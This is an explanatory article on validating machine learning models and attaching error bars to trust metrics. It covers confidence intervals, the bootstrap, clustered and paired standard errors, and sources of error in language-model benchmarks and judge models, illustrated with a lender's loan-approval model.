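# Testing machine learning models for trustworthiness and reporting the uncertainty of the results

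## Model validation, the dimensions of trust and what a test result is

A machine learning model is a program that makes predictions using a rule learned from past examples. A bank that wants to predict who will repay a loan supplies records of earlier borrowers, and a learning algorithm finds the pattern that connects income, debts and other details with repayment. In model validation, people independent of the developers assess whether such a model works for its intended use and where it fails. US banks have had official guidance on the practice since 2011. Validators test accuracy and other properties, such as fairness and resistance to attack. Each of these properties is a dimension of trust. Validators can test a model on only a limited number of cases, so each result is an estimate, and part of the validator's job is to work out how large its error may be.

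Machine learning models need validation more than ordinary software does. Michael Hind of IBM Research explained why at a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) workshop, as recorded in the *AI Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary Report*. In both cases a tester feeds in an input and checks the output against the expected one. With ordinary software, the tester can often define the corner cases in advance because the rules are written down. With a learned model, the corner cases are often ill-defined or unknown. A good overall score is also not enough to validate a model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Varshney, 2019) points out that the superhuman results reported in the news hold only in the average case.

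### Who builds, who tests and who reads the results

*A Human-Centered Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual division of labour. A business owner asks for a model and states its purpose, how to measure its effectiveness, and any constraints, such as a limit on bias or a required level of explainability. A data scientist selects data and tunes algorithms until a candidate model meets the request. The model validator then tests that candidate, possibly on a different dataset, and independently measures the metrics the business owner chose. The validator may also build a "challenge" model to see whether a simpler and therefore less risky model would work as well. If the validator approves the candidate, an operations engineer puts it into use, monitors it and sends it back if it performs poorly. In some organisations the validator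 only supplies findings, and other people decide whether to deploy the model.

The validator is only partly independent in this scheme because the business owner chooses what the validator measures, so a property that nobody asked about could go untested. *A Brief Overview of AI Governance for Responsible Machine Learning Systems* (2022) gives the validator a wider role. The validator checks that the model is robust and performs as expected for the business use, and identifies the possible consequences of its limitations and assumptions. The validator then documents all the findings and shares them with the people concerned.

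Validators also vary in how independent they are of the developer. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) describes internal assessments as cheaper but open to conflicts of interest, and external ones as more objective but at risk of leaking proprietary information. US banking combines the two. Under SR 11-7, the guidance the paper cites (SR 26-2 is its successor), an independent group inside the bank assesses the model, and its work feeds into periodic outside audits. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024) lists conceptual soundness and outcome analysis among the key components of validation. Conceptual soundness concerns whether the model's design suits its purpose. Outcome analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened and includes most of the statistical work in validation.

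Sometimes the validator has no contact with the developers, for instance when a company has bought the model from a vendor. Piorkowski and colleagues liken this to a home inspection, in which the inspector judges the house as it stands without knowing much about how it was built. At a minimum, the validator must be able to send inputs to the model and examine the outputs. Access to the training data allows more tests.

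The findings go into a structured record, which IBM's researchers call a factsheet, and its readers need different information from it. According to Richards and colleagues, a validator may need details of how the data scientist selected and cleaned the data, a business owner wants to know whether the model meets the business need, and a regulator may need a compliance report. Readers can also include the loan officer who uses the model and the applicant whose loan depends on it. Few loan officers or applicants will know how to judge whether a score of 85% is reliable unless the record includes an explanation.

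### Testing every dimension with error bars

Kush Varshney, an IBM researcher who wrote *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022), has proposed attaching an error bar to every trust result. An error bar is a line on a chart that extends to either side of a measured value and shows how far the true value may plausibly lie from it.

*FactSheets* (2018), IBM's original proposal for factsheets, asked suppliers of AI services to describe their testing methods and results under headings that followed the elements of trust. Varshney's slides from September 2020, *Trustworthy Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, phrased those elements as plain questions (is it accurate? is it fair? did anyone tamper with it?) and included the model validator in the process, but did not ask for error bars. A year later, a slide in Varshney's *Trustworthy AI* (2021) said that "all elements of trust should be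 tested and reported with error bars". The same slide adds that test results, once computed, become facts that people can collect, report and reason about.

Varshney derives the elements of trust from what makes a person trustworthy, using the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge as the example. Varshney cites a single run on 12 October 2019 as evidence of Kipchoge's competence, and fifteen marathons, of which Kipchoge won thirteen and came second in one and eighth in another, as evidence of reliability. The other two elements are openness and selflessness. For a model, competence corresponds to accuracy; reliability to fairness and robustness; openness to explainability, transparency and the communication of uncertainty; and selflessness to social good. A benchmark score published without an error bar resembles the single run more than the record of fifteen races, because it doesn't show how much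 the result could vary.

The 2021 slides give the principle in one line, without a formula for the error bars or a worked example. The principle is much easier to apply to some elements than to others. Accuracy is a proportion, and statisticians have long known how to compute the error of a proportion, but there is less agreement even on what to measure for explainability.

### Five dimensions and the harms behind them

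Piorkowski and colleagues reduce the elements of trust to five dimensions that a validator can measure with only the model and its data.

| Dimension | What the validator looks at | Example of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Performance and uncertainty | How accurate the predictions are, and how much confidence each one deserves | A pricing model overestimates what customers will pay, and the business loses them |
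| Fairness | Whether the model treats one group less favourably than another when the groups do not differ in any relevant way | A credit model favours applicants from one ethnic group |
| Privacy | Whether outsiders can extract personal information from the trained model | Someone who has the model, but not the training data, infers sensitive facts about the people in that data |
| Adversarial robustness | Whether an attacker can manipulate the output | An attacker makes nearly invisible changes to an image, and the model misclassifies it wildly |
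| Explainability | Whether a person can learn why the model made a particular decision | A loan officer cannot see that a borderline refusal left out something important, and lets it stand |

The list is deliberately incomplete, and other lists divide the dimensions differently. Hind's own list at the NIST workshop included uncertainty and generalizability as separate risks. Not every dimension matters for every model. Fairness between people is irrelevant to a model that predicts manufacturing defects, and attacks are less of a worry for a model that runs behind a company's firewall.

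To measure a dimension of trust, a validator needs a metric, a defined calculation that expresses it as a number. Piorkowski and colleagues ask that a metric be valid, meaning that it measures the intended property, and reliable, meaning that it gives the same value unless the model changes. Where the calculation involves chance, they recommend repeating it and reporting the average and the spread. They also want a difference between two models' scores to indicate a meaningful difference in risk, which is hard to judge without knowing how much of the difference in scores is due to chance.

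### A lender's model

An invented lender uses a model that reads a loan application and recommends approving or refusing it. This task is common. Varshney describes a real project on pay-as-you-go solar power in rural India, where the model had to predict which applicants would finish paying for their systems and whose systems the company would have to repossess.

The lender's validator tests the model on 2,000 past borrowers whose records the developers did not use for training. The lender gave all of them loans, so the validator knows who repaid. The model's recommendation is correct if it is to approve someone who repaid or refuse someone who did not. It is correct for 1,700 of the 2,000 borrowers, or 85%.

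Of the borrowers, 1,900 are in group A and 100 are in group B, and the lender has a duty to treat both groups fairly. The model would approve 1,140 people in group A (60%) and 48 in group B (48%).

### From a sample to an estimate

The lender mainly wants to know how the model will do on the people who apply next, rather than on these 2,000, whose loans are already on its books. In statistics, the population is the whole set of people or cases that a question is about, and the sample is the part of it that somebody has examined. Piorkowski and colleagues point out that nobody can test this kind of model on all possible applicants.

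The validator therefore has to distinguish the target quantity from the estimate. The target quantity is the unknown true value that the test is meant to estimate, which here is the share of cases the model would get right across a stated population under stated conditions. The estimate is the 85% that the validator found in the sample.

Varshney (2022), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Safety and Teaming*, gives the same distinction in the notation of machine learning. Let *h* be the model, *X* the details of a case and *Y* the true outcome, and let the loss *L* be 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. The target is the expected loss over the population,

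*R*(*h*) = E[*L*(*h*(*X*), *Y*)],

and the estimate is the average loss over the *m* cases in the sample,

*R*ₘ(*h*) = (1/*m*) Σ *L*(*h*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ).

For the lender, the average loss is 300/2,000, or 0.15, and accuracy is one minus that. As *m* grows, the average approaches the expected loss. Varshney warns that when the training sample is small, the model with the lowest average loss on it may still have a high expected loss, because it has fitted chance features of those cases. For this reason, a validator wants to test the model on borrowers whose data the developers did not use, and *A Brief Overview of AI Governance* lists performance inside and outside the training sample among the things to check.

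Even with fresh borrowers, the score depends partly on which ones happen to be sampled. Suppose the model's true accuracy is exactly 85%, and a hundred validators each draw their own random sample of 2,000 borrowers. Few will count exactly 1,700 correct recommendations; one might count 1,688 and another 1,719. The typical distance from 1,700 is about 16 borrowers, or 0.8 of a percentage point. The typical size of the error in an estimate over repeated sampling is called the standard error. A validator with only one sample can still estimate it from the score and the number of cases.

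The standard error depends heavily on the number of cases. For group B's approval rate, which is based on 100 people, it is about 5 percentage points.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. For the lender's model, going roughly two standard errors either side of 85% gives a 95% confidence interval from 83.4% to 86.6%. The 95% describes the method that produced the range. If all hundred validators computed an interval this way, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true accuracy, and the validators whose intervals missed it could not tell from their own data. The share of intervals that contain the true value is the method's coverage. Some charts draw error bars one standard error long and others draw the full 95% interval, so a reader needs to know which.

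People easily overlook these ranges. Piorkowski and colleagues note that news organisations often report that one political candidate is beating another when the gap is within the poll's margin of error, and that the same could happen with AI risk scores. If a rival model scored 85.5% on a different 2,000 borrowers, the lender would have no good reason to call it the better model.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the 2,000 borrowers are a random sample of the population in question, which is not quite true because the lender's records omit people it refused in the past.

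### Two kinds of uncertainty

The interval from 83.4% to 86.6% expresses test-result uncertainty, which is how far a measured score for the model's overall performance may lie from the target quantity. Predictive uncertainty is the model's actual or reported uncertainty about a single prediction.

Varshney illustrates predictive uncertainty with a model that helps to diagnose skin disease and attaches a confidence level to each diagnosis. When the confidence is low, the dermatologist decides instead. Varshney classes this as a "safe fail", a design that keeps a system safe when it cannot do its intended job. The dermatologist needs a confidence level for each patient, which an error bar on the model's overall accuracy would not provide.

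*Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) makes a wider case for showing people this second kind. It argues that an explanation of a model's behaviour may not be enough for people to judge whether the model is wrong or lacks the knowledge to do the task.

The lender has both kinds of uncertainty. Say the model gives one applicant a 97% chance of repaying and another a 55% chance, and recommends approving both. A sensible loan officer looks harder at the second. If the validator tests the model on 20,000 borrowers instead of 2,000, the standard error of the accuracy falls from 0.8 to about 0.25 of a percentage point, but the second applicant's predicted chance stays at 55%. That figure may reflect real unpredictability, because people in that position repay about half the time. Or the developers' data may have contained few people like this applicant, a lack of knowledge that more training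 data could fix. Varshney calls the first cause aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty.

Test-result uncertainty and predictive uncertainty are easy to confuse, partly because the same words are used for both. In the 2021 slides, "uncertainty quantification" refers to predictive uncertainty, a research topic that Varshney sums up as whether the model knows when it doesn't know. The error bars on the elements of trust show uncertainty in the test results. Both kinds arise when a validator checks a model's predicted probabilities. If the model gives some borrowers a 55% chance of repaying, the validator can check whether about 55% of them repaid. That result comes from a sample, usually a small one, so it needs its own error bar.

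## What a score estimates and how its uncertainty is computed

The validator treated the lender's 85% as an estimate of the model's accuracy on the wider population of borrowers, with a standard error of 0.8 points. The same score can also describe the model's accuracy on just these 2,000 borrowers. That accuracy is exactly 85%, with no uncertainty, because the model gives the same recommendation every time it is given the same application.

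### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

People who test language models also have to choose between the two. A language model is a program that responds to text with text. Evaluators usually test it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and report the share it got right. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities that this share can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is the model's expected accuracy on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its expected accuracy on all potential questions similar to them.

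The word "expected" is needed because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. For benchmark accuracy, this randomness is the only source of error, and an evaluator can make the error as small as they like by rerunning the test and averaging the scores. Generalized accuracy also has error from the choice of questions, because a different set might have been easier or harder. Rerunning the same questions doesn't reduce this error, so the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider.

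Two models can therefore differ in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Suppose a rival model makes the correct recommendation for 1,720 of the lender's 2,000 borrowers, 20 more than the first model. The rival is certainly better on those borrowers, but the gap might be due to chance, so it might not be better on the wider population. A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large. NIST's *New Report*, a web summary of the study, notes that some pairs of language models had significantly different benchmark accuracy but not significantly different generalized accuracy.

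A validator approving a model for future use nearly always wants generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is enough when the model will be used only on the test cases. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses a model to classify a fixed collection of texts and no others.

Unlike the lender's wider population, which consists of real people, the wider population of benchmark questions is usually imaginary, because nobody drew the questions at random from a larger set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes this population as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. An interval for generalized accuracy therefore applies to questions like the ones in the test, and the validator still has to judge whether the tasks the model will be used for resemble them.

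### What a mixed model adds

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). They compared several ways of computing the intervals. The simplest method averages the scores on the *n* questions and divides their standard deviation by √*n*. On GPQA-Diamond, its intervals for benchmark accuracy were much too wide because it counts the variation between questions as error even though the questions are fixed. For generalized accuracy, the simple method was valid, but running each question several times made the intervals narrower. A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) made them narrower still. All the methods gave similar estimates of the accuracy itself.

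A GLMM is a statistical model of the test results. In a common form for right-or-wrong answers, the probability *p* that language model *j* answers question *i* correctly follows

log( *p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ) ) = *a*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ,

where *a*ⱼ is the ability of the language model and *b*ᵢ is how easy the question is. The analyst treats the *b*ᵢ as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the width of that curve from the data. Generalized accuracy is then the average of *p* over the whole curve, including questions that nobody has written.

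The extra precision comes from extra assumptions. This form of GLMM assumes that an easier question raises every model's log-odds of success by the same amount, and that question difficulty follows a bell curve. A benchmark made of very easy and very hard questions, with few in between, would fit that curve badly. NIST says that a GLMM gives similar estimates with less uncertainty when it is "well specified", and that evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data. If they skip the checks, they may get a narrow interval that is wrong.

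A GLMM also estimates how difficult each question is, which an average score does not show. NIST's estimates showed that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models, and that a question's difficulty for the models was only weakly related to the difficulty label its writer gave it. Either different things are difficult for people and language models, or some of the labels are wrong.

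The method can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of the models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading simple tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the tables, the models did well on some questions and badly on others, but were fairly consistent on any one question. On the logic task, their results varied less between questions and more between runs. A user who needs the same answer every time would prefer the pattern on the tables.

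### The standard error of a proportion

Most validators will not need a GLMM. Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, starts from much simpler formulas. Let *s*ᵢ be the score on question *i* and *s̄* the average score. The standard error of the average is

SE = √( Var(*s*) / *n* ).

When each score is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, this becomes

SE = √( *s̄*(1 − *s̄*) / *n* ).

For the lender, 0.85 × 0.15 is 0.1275. Dividing by 2,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0080, or 0.8 percentage points. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores closely follows a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The lender's interval is therefore 85% plus or minus 1.96 × 0.8 percentage points, or 83.4% to 86.6%. Statisticians call this the normal approximation, or the Wald interval.

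The right-or-wrong formula applies only when each answer is scored as right or wrong. Miller notes that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models also used it for fractional scores, which tends to make the intervals too wide. Most evaluators report no statistics: Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any.

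Because *n* is under a square root, halving the error requires four times as many cases. Anglin calculated that if the true accuracy is 85%, a validator needs 199 cases for a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points, and 786 for one of plus or minus 2.5 points. These totals include only the cases used to calculate the score, which may be far fewer than the cases in the test. Recall, for example, is the share of actual positives that a model finds, so only the positives count. If a quarter of the cases are positive, the validator needs four times as many cases in all.

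### Small samples

The normal approximation works well for 2,000 borrowers and badly for 20. Suppose one slice of the test data, such as applicants under 25 with no credit history, contains 20 people. If the model is right about all 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. If it is right about 19, the interval runs from 85.4% to 104.6%, even though accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

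The approximation also fails in ordinary, less extreme cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true accuracies and measured how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy, which is called its coverage. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time. Anglin ran similar simulations and found that with fewer than 50 cases and a high true accuracy, coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less. Small tests are common because good questions are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues cite a benchmark of 510 legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to build.

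The Wilson interval fixes most of the problem. The normal approximation computes the standard error from the observed score, which is why a perfect score appears to have no error. Wilson's method instead considers every possible true accuracy, computes the standard error that each one would imply, and keeps those that lie within 1.96 of their own standard errors from the observed score. Take the 20 correct recommendations out of 20. If the true accuracy were 80%, the standard error would be 8.9 points, and a score of 100% would be 2.2 standard errors away, so 80% is out. If it were 90%, the score would be only 1.5 standard errors away, so 90% stays in. The general formula, with *p̂* for the observed proportion and *z* = 1.96, is

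( *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ).

The effect is roughly the same as adding two successes and two failures to the data. This pulls the centre of the interval towards 50%, strongly for 20 cases and hardly at all for 2,000.

A Bayesian interval is computed differently but gives a similar result. The validator begins with a prior, a probability distribution describing what they believe about the accuracy before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. Bowyer and colleagues use a flat prior, in which every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After *S* correct answers out of *n*, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *n* − *S*), which most statistical software can compute. The interval is the middle 95% of this distribution.

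| Lender's result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 of 2,000 correct | 83.4% to 86.6% | 83.4% to 86.5% | 83.4% to 86.5% |
| 48 of 100 approved in group B | 38% to 58% | 38% to 58% | 38% to 58% |
| 19 of 20 correct in a slice | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 76.2% to 98.8% |
| 20 of 20 correct in a slice | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

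The methods agree for group B, even though it has only 100 people, because its approval rate is close to 50%. They disagree most when the sample is small and the score is near 0% or 100%.

Bayesian intervals require a prior, and the usual objection is that the choice of prior is arbitrary. In their main simulations, Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same flat distribution that they used as the prior. This favours the Bayesian method, so these results can't settle the objection. They also tried models that mostly did well or mostly did badly, which matched the prior poorly. The Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the normal approximation. The Wilson interval needs no prior and is just as easy to compute. The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is wider than necessary.

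Miller recommends the normal approximation on the assumption that there are many questions. Bowyer and colleagues argue against it but accept that it works with thousands of questions. They decline to name an exact number at which it becomes safe. Since the Wilson interval is no worse for large samples, a validator can use it for every simple proportion without deciding whether the sample is large enough for the normal approximation.

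### The bootstrap

Some scores are not simple proportions, and the formulas above do not apply to them. A common one is F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the cases a model marks as positive that really are positive:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The bootstrap is a general method for such scores. The validator draws 2,000 borrowers at random from the 2,000 in the sample, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. They compute the score on this new sample, repeat the process a thousand times or more, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The variation in the score across these resamples approximates its variation across real samples.

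The bootstrap does badly on small samples. If the model is right about all 20 applicants in a slice, it is right about all 20 in every resample, so the interval has no width. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for accuracy and F1 contained the true value too rarely, and Arawjo warns against using them for tests of fewer than 100 items. Miller considers them unnecessary for ordinary averages.

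Anglin's fix for the bootstrap is to add four invented cases before resampling: a true positive, a false positive, a true negative and a false negative. In simulations where 10% of cases were positive and samples had 30 to 100 cases, ordinary bootstrap intervals for F1 rarely reached even 90% coverage. With the four added cases, coverage was almost always about 95% or higher. Bowyer and colleagues get good intervals for F1 with a Bayesian method that also amounts to adding one to each of the four counts.

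### Cases that come in clusters

All the methods so far treat the cases as independent, but often they are not. A reading test may have ten questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage will get several of them wrong. Ten such questions carry less information than ten questions about different passages.

Suppose the lender's borrowers applied in groups of five through local agents, and that agents differ in how carefully they fill in the forms. The model will tend to be right about all of a careful agent's clients and wrong about several of a careless one's. Let the correlation between the results of two borrowers with the same agent be 0.3. The variance of a cluster's total score is the sum of five individual variances and 20 covariances, one for each ordered pair of borrowers, and each covariance is 0.3 times a variance. The total is 5 + 20 × 0.3 = 11 variances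 instead of 5, which is 2.2 times as large. In general, for clusters of size *m* and correlation *ρ*, the variance grows by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

The 2,000 borrowers give about as much information as 909 independent ones. The standard error therefore grows by a factor of 1.48, the square root of 2,000/909, from 0.8 to about 1.2 percentage points. The interval widens to between 82.7% and 87.3%.

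Large clusters inflate the standard error even when the correlation within them is tiny. If the 2,000 borrowers came from four branches of 500 each and the correlation were 0.01, the design effect would be about 6 and the standard error almost 2 points.

A validator can also compute the clustered standard error directly, without estimating *ρ*. Miller's formula adds a term for every pair of cases in the same cluster *c*:

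SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ_c Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} (*s*ᵢ,c − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ,c − *s̄*).

Each term is positive when both cases scored above the average or both scored below it. If results within clusters are unrelated, the terms roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error. When Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions per passage, roughly tripled from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, it rose by only 10%.

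The formula needs a reasonable number of clusters. The lender has 400, which is plenty, but some benchmarks have fewer than ten. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tests the effect of having few clusters, using a benchmark that generates many versions of the same school mathematics problem from a template. The standard deviation of the score across draws of 100 problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. The ordinary interval stayed about the same width, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

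The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters instead of single cases, raised the coverage with 10 templates to 85%. On a programming benchmark, Qiu found that the same method had 53% coverage when 40 tasks came from two code repositories. Its coverage was 0% when all 40 came from one, because a single repository gives no information about how repositories differ.

Qiu corrects for this by estimating the correlation from earlier results on other sources and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to 93–98% for the mathematics problems and about 95% for the programming tasks. It worked less well for a score that credits a model if any of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage with 10 templates reached only 76%. When there are few clusters and no earlier results, Anglin recommends computing a Wilson interval (or the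 similar Agresti-Coull interval) from the reduced sample size, with a further correction for the small number of clusters. In simulations with 20 people who each contributed about 30 texts, the corrected Agresti-Coull interval had 94.7% coverage.

### Repeated runs of the same question

Running each question several times reduces the error from a language model's randomness. Miller writes the score on a question as *s*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ, where *x*ᵢ is the model's average score on that question over endless runs and *ε*ᵢ is the luck of one run. If *σ*ᵢ² is the variance of that luck and each question gets *K* runs, the variance of the estimated generalized accuracy is

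( Var(*x*) + E[*σ*ᵢ²]/*K* ) / *n*.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the two parts of a score's variance data noise and prediction noise. Running the model more times on each question reduces the prediction noise, but only adding questions reduces the data noise, which is Var(*x*)/*n* for *n* questions. If the score is meant to estimate accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, only the prediction noise contributes to its uncertainty.

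Miller considers a case where the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance within a question is 1/6. For a test of 200 questions, the standard errors are as follows.

| Runs per question | Generalized accuracy | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 points | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.9 points |
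| No limit | 2.0 points | 0 |

Running the model more than about ten times barely improves the estimate of generalized accuracy, and an evaluator would do better to write more questions. Repeated runs would not help the lender, because its model's outputs do not vary between runs.

When a model answers the same 200 questions in ten runs, the ten answers to each question form a cluster, so treating all 2,000 answers as independent is a common mistake. Miller advises averaging the ten scores for each question and computing the standard error from the 200 averages.

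Miller also warns against removing the randomness by turning down the temperature, the setting that controls how much a language model varies its choice of words. This changes the behaviour under test and can make the score less precise. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and rerunning the questions cannot reduce it.

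### Comparing two models on the same cases

The rival model is right about 1,720 borrowers, or 86%. If the validator knows only the two totals, the standard error of the difference is

SE(difference) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² ),

which comes to 1.1 points. The difference is 1 point, and its 95% interval runs from −1.2 to 3.2. Since the interval includes zero, the rival may be no better.

But both models judged the same 2,000 borrowers, and only the borrowers on whom they disagree help show which model is better. Suppose both models are right about 1,670 borrowers and both are wrong about 250. Of the other 80, the rival is right about 50 and the original model about 30. A paired comparison scores each borrower +1 if only the rival is right, −1 if only the original is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 20/2,000, still 1 point. The variance of these scores is 80/2,000 − 0.01², or 0.0399,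 so the standard error is √(0.0399/2,000), or 0.45 points. The interval now runs from about 0.1 to 1.9 points and excludes zero.

The data and the difference are the same, but the error is less than half as large. An unusually difficult set of borrowers would lower both scores together, and subtracting one score from the other cancels that effect. Miller expresses the gain through the correlation between the two models' scores:

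SE(paired)² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × Corr(*s*_A, *s*_B).

In the example the correlation is 0.84, which is high. In Miller's invented examples for language models it ranges from 0.37 to 0.64, so the gain from pairing is smaller. Pairing requires no extra testing if the validator has kept the results for each case.

Right-or-wrong results can also be compared with McNemar's test, a standard significance test that uses only the questions on which the models disagree. If one model is right on 50 of these and the other on 30, the test computes the probability that 80 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly. The usual version gives about 3%. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free software library that runs this test and most of the other methods above on a table of results for each question.

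The interval from 0.1 to 1.9 assumes that borrowers are independent. If the differences between the models also cluster by agent, a correlation of just 0.08 would widen the interval enough to include zero. The validator should therefore apply the clustered formula to the paired scores before reporting that the rival is better.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a paired Bayesian method for tests with few questions, but Arawjo found that its performance gets worse beyond about 125 questions. The ordinary paired formula is therefore the better choice for the lender's 2,000 borrowers.

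Published rankings often report only total scores. Chandrahas reanalysed the scores of nine language models on MMLU, a benchmark with 14,042 questions, using an unpaired test because the answers to individual questions were not public. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some of these gaps would probably have been significant in a paired test, so three is best read as an upper limit on the number of non-significant gaps.

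A validator can use the same arithmetic to plan a test. To detect a true difference of *δ* in 80% of tests, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases must be about

*n* = 7.85 × (variance of the paired scores) / *δ*².

With typical values for language models, Miller finds that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. With a variance of 0.0399, the lender needs about 3,100 borrowers to detect a 1-point difference. With 2,000, the validator would miss a true 1-point advantage about four times in ten.

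### Two intervals on one leaderboard

The uncertainty interval for a score depends on which quantity the score is meant to estimate. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, November 2026) tested seven language models on 100 programming tasks written by professional engineers, with five runs per task and partial credit for incomplete work. It reports two intervals for each score. The task-sampling interval, which corresponds to generalized accuracy, treats the 100 tasks as a sample and shows how far the score might move on a different but equally reasonable set. The run-to-run interval, which corresponds to benchmark accuracy, keeps the tasks fixed and shows how far the score might move if the same model tried them again.

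The task-sampling intervals ranged from ±3.3 to ±5.5 points and the run-to-run intervals from ±0.4 to ±1.9. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 67.3%, 3.6 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 63.7%. Combining their run-to-run intervals gives the gap an error of about ±2.4 points, so Claude Opus 5.5 appears to be better on these 100 tasks. The paired interval over tasks runs from −1.4 to 9.7 points and includes zero, so GPT-6 Astra might do as well or better on other tasks of the same kind. A company choosing a model for its own programming work needs the paired interval over tasks. Vrdoljak and colleagues use the task-sampling interval on their public leaderboard, and note that leaderboards with only run-to-run intervals understate how much a ranking depends on the choice of tasks.

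Each model's run-to-run interval comes from only five overall scores, too few to measure the spread well. Claude Fable 5.1 has the narrowest interval, ±0.4, although its results on individual tasks varied more between runs than any other model's, with an average standard deviation of 16.9 points. With that much variation, averaging over 100 tasks and five runs would give an interval of about ±1.5, so the ±0.4 interval is probably narrow by chance.

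The task-sampling intervals treat the 100 tasks as independent, but only 17 engineers wrote them, about six each. If a model's scores on tasks by the same engineer had a correlation of 0.1, the intervals would need to be about 20% wider. Claude Opus 5.5's interval would grow from ±4.7 to about ±5.7 points.

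## Errors that a larger test set does not remove

Every interval described so far gets narrower as the validator adds cases, but some errors stay the same size no matter how many cases there are. An interval that omits these errors becomes more misleading as the test set grows, because it narrows around the wrong value.

Suppose the lender also uses a language model to write letters explaining its decisions to refused applicants. The validator has a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers, mark 2,000 of these letters as acceptable or not. It accepts 85%, so the sampling standard error is again 0.8 points. A different judge model might have accepted 83% or 88% of the same letters. If a judge's score is typically 2 points off for this reason, and the two errors are independent, the total standard error is

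√(0.8² + 2²) = 2.15 points.

Grading four times as many letters halves the sampling error, but the total error falls only to 2.04. If we instead average the scores of four judges whose errors are independent, the judge error halves and the total error falls to 1.28.

A validator who counts only sampling error would report 85% plus or minus 1.6 points. Intervals computed this way would contain the true figure only about 53% of the time. With 8,000 letters, the intervals would shrink to plus or minus 0.8 points and contain the true figure about 30% of the time.

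### Total evaluation error

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found a similar fall in coverage using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous language models' answers. Three judge models scored 4,676 of these comparisons under five wordings of the instructions. Intervals from one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but coverage fell to 78% with 2,000. The "true" score was the average over all the judges and wordings, so the experiment measures how much one set-up differs from the others, not how much the judges differ from human voters.

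Messing calls the combined error "total evaluation error." The method for estimating it comes from generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests graded by human raters. The method treats each score as an overall average plus several deviations. One item may be harder than another, one wording of the prompt may make judges stricter, and one judge may be more lenient. Some deviations come from a combination of these factors, as when a judge is harsh on one particular item. Rerun noise is whatever changes when the same judge grades the same item again.

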